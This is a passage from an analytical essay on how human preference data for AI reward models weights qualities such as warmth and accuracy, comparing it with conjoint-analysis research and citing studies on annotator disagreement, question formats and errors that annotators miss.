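The weights differ so much between sources that a developer who combines their data may be training on contradictory values. For example, jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

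Some of the differences come from the answers rather than the people. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and those answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed in content. We can infer the weight of a quality from a dataset only if the quality varies within pairs, just as a conjoint study in which every laptop costs $900 can't measure how much people care about price.

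The penalty for sustainability shows how easily one can misread a weight. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and found that the question usually had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, even in answers to people who ask about it.

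On average, the features improved on guessing 67% as much as an ordinary reward model did, so they miss a good part of what drives the choices. Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly picked inactive features.

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those choices and the lists of numbers probably do not capture it. For the example of X and Y, their results can therefore provide some evidence about the weight people give to warmth but very little about the weight they give to accuracy.

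Another method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has an AI model turn people's choices into written principles. Movva and colleagues found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences with their own method as with this one, including LMArena users' tendency to vote against refusals. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines the inside of a reward model instead of the feedback, and finds features associated with preferred answers, such as ethical considerations and structured calculation. Developers can use this to check whether the model has learned the weights they wanted.

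### Asking about chatbots directly

*Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026) is a choice-based conjoint study. The researchers first had 414 Americans pick the most and least important items from lists of features, and used the results to select six features. Another 268 people then each chose between two hypothetical chatbots eight times. Each feature had two levels and varied independently of the others.

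| Feature | Part-worth | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflects back what the user says | 1.26 | 21% |
| Assesses several symptoms, not just basic screening | 1.25 | 21% |
| Puts the user in contact with a health community | 1.09 | 18% |
| Follows up after the conversation | 0.87 | 15% |
| Gives detailed explanations | 0.83 | 14% |
| Offers a wide scope of help | 0.62 | 10% |

(I calculated the importances from the part-worths.)

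The design gives clean weights, but they apply to descriptions of chatbots rather than to their actual outputs. Someone who likes the phrase "reflective listening" may be irritated by a chatbot that keeps paraphrasing what they have just typed. Participants also could not reject both chatbots, and the standard errors of 0.13 to 0.19 leave the order of several features uncertain.

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, 2026), 191 caregivers read GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections, written in styles that ranged from brief to empathetic. They rated each answer on eight qualities and gave it an overall satisfaction score, for 1,146 evaluations in all. Before seeing any answers, they had also rated how important each quality was.

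Beforehand, the caregivers put accuracy and credibility first, but usefulness had the largest effect in the regression on overall satisfaction. One more point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction score by 2.5, compared with 2.2 for thoroughness and 1.5 for warmth. Covering many aspects of the question had no significant effect. The MBA students' stated weights for salary had differed from their estimated weights in a similar way.

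I would be cautious about concluding that caregivers care less about accuracy than they say. Each person rated the qualities and the overall answer at the same time, so someone who liked an answer may have given it high marks for everything. Usefulness is also close in meaning to overall satisfaction. If nearly all the answers looked accurate, accuracy could not have affected the scores much.

### Which lessons from conjoint research carry over?

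Conjoint researchers have learned a good deal about collecting judgments, but text differs enough from laptops that their advice needs separate evidence. Some of it has been through such a test:

| Lesson | Status for AI feedback |
| --- | --- |
| Vary the qualities independently | Shown |
| Repeat questions to measure reliability | Inferred |
| Separate annotators' noise from their values | Partly shown |
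| Test on a different task from the training task | Shown |
| Match the format to the decision | Inferred |
| Combine formats | Shown for prediction, inferred for weights |

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training on rewritten pairs in which the version with the added quality counted as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This improvement is limited and relies on the researchers' view of which version is worse. A developer who wants to measure weights could instead vary the qualities independently, as with the four laptops, by writing each answer in four versions (accurate or inaccurate, and warm or neutral) and letting annotators judge them.

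Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments per pair, but from three different people, so disagreement could reflect either carelessness or differences in taste. Compar:IA's data have no user identifiers, so nobody can check how consistent its voters are. Unless the same people answer the same questions more than once, a developer cannot calculate the highest hit rate a reward model could reach. The consistency of people answering political surveys may be a poor guide to that of annotators.

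Movva and colleagues let the weight of each quality vary between annotators. The weight of paragraphs versus bullet points varied most, with an estimated 18% of annotators preferring paragraphs and the rest preferring lists. Noise alone would not reverse anyone's weights, so this split suggests that the annotators' values differ.

A case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows the same thing on a small scale. Seven people compared two answers, and all agreed that A was warmer and B more direct, but three preferred A and four preferred B. They saw the same levels but apparently weighted them differently. Of 21 AI judges, 15 preferred the warmer answer. Some disagreement in ratings also follows a pattern, as *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that people under 45 gave lower scores than older people to toxic answers and to answers with personal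 stories.

An ordinary reward model ignores differences in the weights people give to qualities and treats all disagreement as noise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices ranks answers by their average share of wins against all the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60 annotators care only about accuracy and 40 care first about warmth. Answer A is the most accurate but cold, while B and C are equally warm and B is more accurate than C. The 60 rank them A, B, C and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B beats C by 100 to 0. B's average share is therefore 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the highest reward even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A. If the data had covered only A and B, A would have gotten the higher reward.

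Testing on a different task can reveal faults that a benchmark misses. After the extra training by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models did about as well on RewardBench as before, so the benchmark had not detected a fault that the rewritten pairs revealed. Pinnell had warned that hit rates could also miss a wrong price weight. The shopping chatbots are a stronger case, because customers' first ratings of them were almost equal but their later regrets differed.

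The conjoint studies imply that the question format should match the decision. By that logic, a company that generates several answers and keeps one should collect comparisons, and a company deciding whether an answer is good enough to send should ask people to accept or reject answers. The Swiss votes support this, because forcing a choice doubled the error in predicting yes-or-no decisions. I know of no equivalent test with AI answers.

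Nvidia's best reward model used both scores and comparisons, which shows that combining them can improve prediction. We don't know whether it also makes the inferred weights more accurate. If ratings imply that a unit of warmth is worth 0.8 units of accuracy and choices imply 0.5, a mixture might give 0.65, which would be an improvement only if the true value lies between the two. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, but simulates all of it, so it cannot show how people's weights change with the question format.

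A joint model like the one in the yoghurt study would at least show whether ratings and choices give different results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that could be a starting point. It assigns a probability to each possible score for an answer and includes Bradley–Terry as a special case.

### Annotators who apply someone else's values

Paid annotators often work from written guidelines, so they are meant to apply the developer's weights instead of their own, as the students did when they bought ski trips for a company. This makes some disagreements easier to interpret, because an annotator who prefers warmth contrary to the guidelines has made a mistake.

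But guidelines are rarely as precise as the bars on the students' screens. The instruction "Accuracy matters more than warmth" is consistent with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, and also with weights of 2.0 and 1.0. Annotators who rate and annotators who choose could both follow it perfectly and still disagree about X and Y.

Precise weights might not be enough either. Suppose the guidelines give accuracy 60% of the weight and warmth 40%, so that X and Y are equal (60 against 1.5 × 40). If annotators even out the weights as much as the students did, they will apply weights of about 57% and 43% and favour Y by 64.5 to 57. Choices might also favour bland answers, for the same reason they favoured middling trips. Both predictions are inferences from results about ski trips, but a developer could test them by giving annotators known weights and checking which format recovers them.

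A developer can also overrule the people who give the feedback. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly voted against a refusal, often in favour of a harmful answer, and reversed up to 1,000 of the votes. This raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9% to 46%, where guessing gives 25%, without significantly changing its other scores. The new weights are arguably better, but they are no longer the users' own. Someone has to decide whose values the data should reflect before choosing a format to measure them.

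### Qualities that annotators cannot judge

One objection to the whole approach is that a quality may have no fixed weight. In the French votes, bold text raised the odds of winning by 39% when people asked for advice and by 15% when they wanted help with writing. The estimate for translations was −12%, though that could be due to chance. In Huang's study, medical disclaimers increased trust when the situation was serious and reduced it when it was not. A single weight for disclaimers would average the two effects and be inaccurate in both situations. Conjoint analysis has the same difficulty with interactions, but the difficulty is likely to be greater for chatbots, because they have to answer almost any question, whereas a laptop survey covers one product.

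A harder problem is that a conjoint profile gives the level of each quality as a fact, while an annotator has to work it out from the output. People can see whether an answer is warm but often can't tell whether it is true. Huang dropped qualities that require medical training to judge, such as agreement with clinical guidelines and potential for harm, and defined accuracy as "perceived correctness". That was sensible for a survey of caregivers, but the weights therefore leave out some of the qualities that matter most to a sick child.

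Suppose annotators give accuracy its full choice weight of 2.0 but notice only a third of the difference in accuracy between X and Y. X's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 2.0 to 0.67, Y's advantage in warmth is still 1.5, and 70% of annotators choose Y. An analyst who measured accuracy with a fact-checker would estimate its weight at 0.67, below that of warmth, and might wrongly conclude that people prefer kind answers to true ones, when these annotators valued accuracy more but missed most of the difference.

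Neither ratings nor choices can show how much people value accuracy when annotators miss errors, and adding more annotators of the same kind will not help, because they all miss the same ones. Experts or fact-checkers can measure accuracy separately while ordinary users judge tone. But someone must then decide how much accuracy is worth relative to warmth, and this can be inferred from users' overall judgments only if the users know how accurate the answers are.

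Developers could tell annotators about errors by marking them before asking for a verdict, but the marks may also affect the verdict in other ways. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) found in *Fool Me, Fool Me* that 61% of users preferred answers with unmarked falsehoods to answers in which the false statements were marked. Some of these users may have disliked reading text full of warnings. A list of errors beside the answer, visible only to annotators, would avoid that problem and give them something closer to the stated levels of a conjoint profile.
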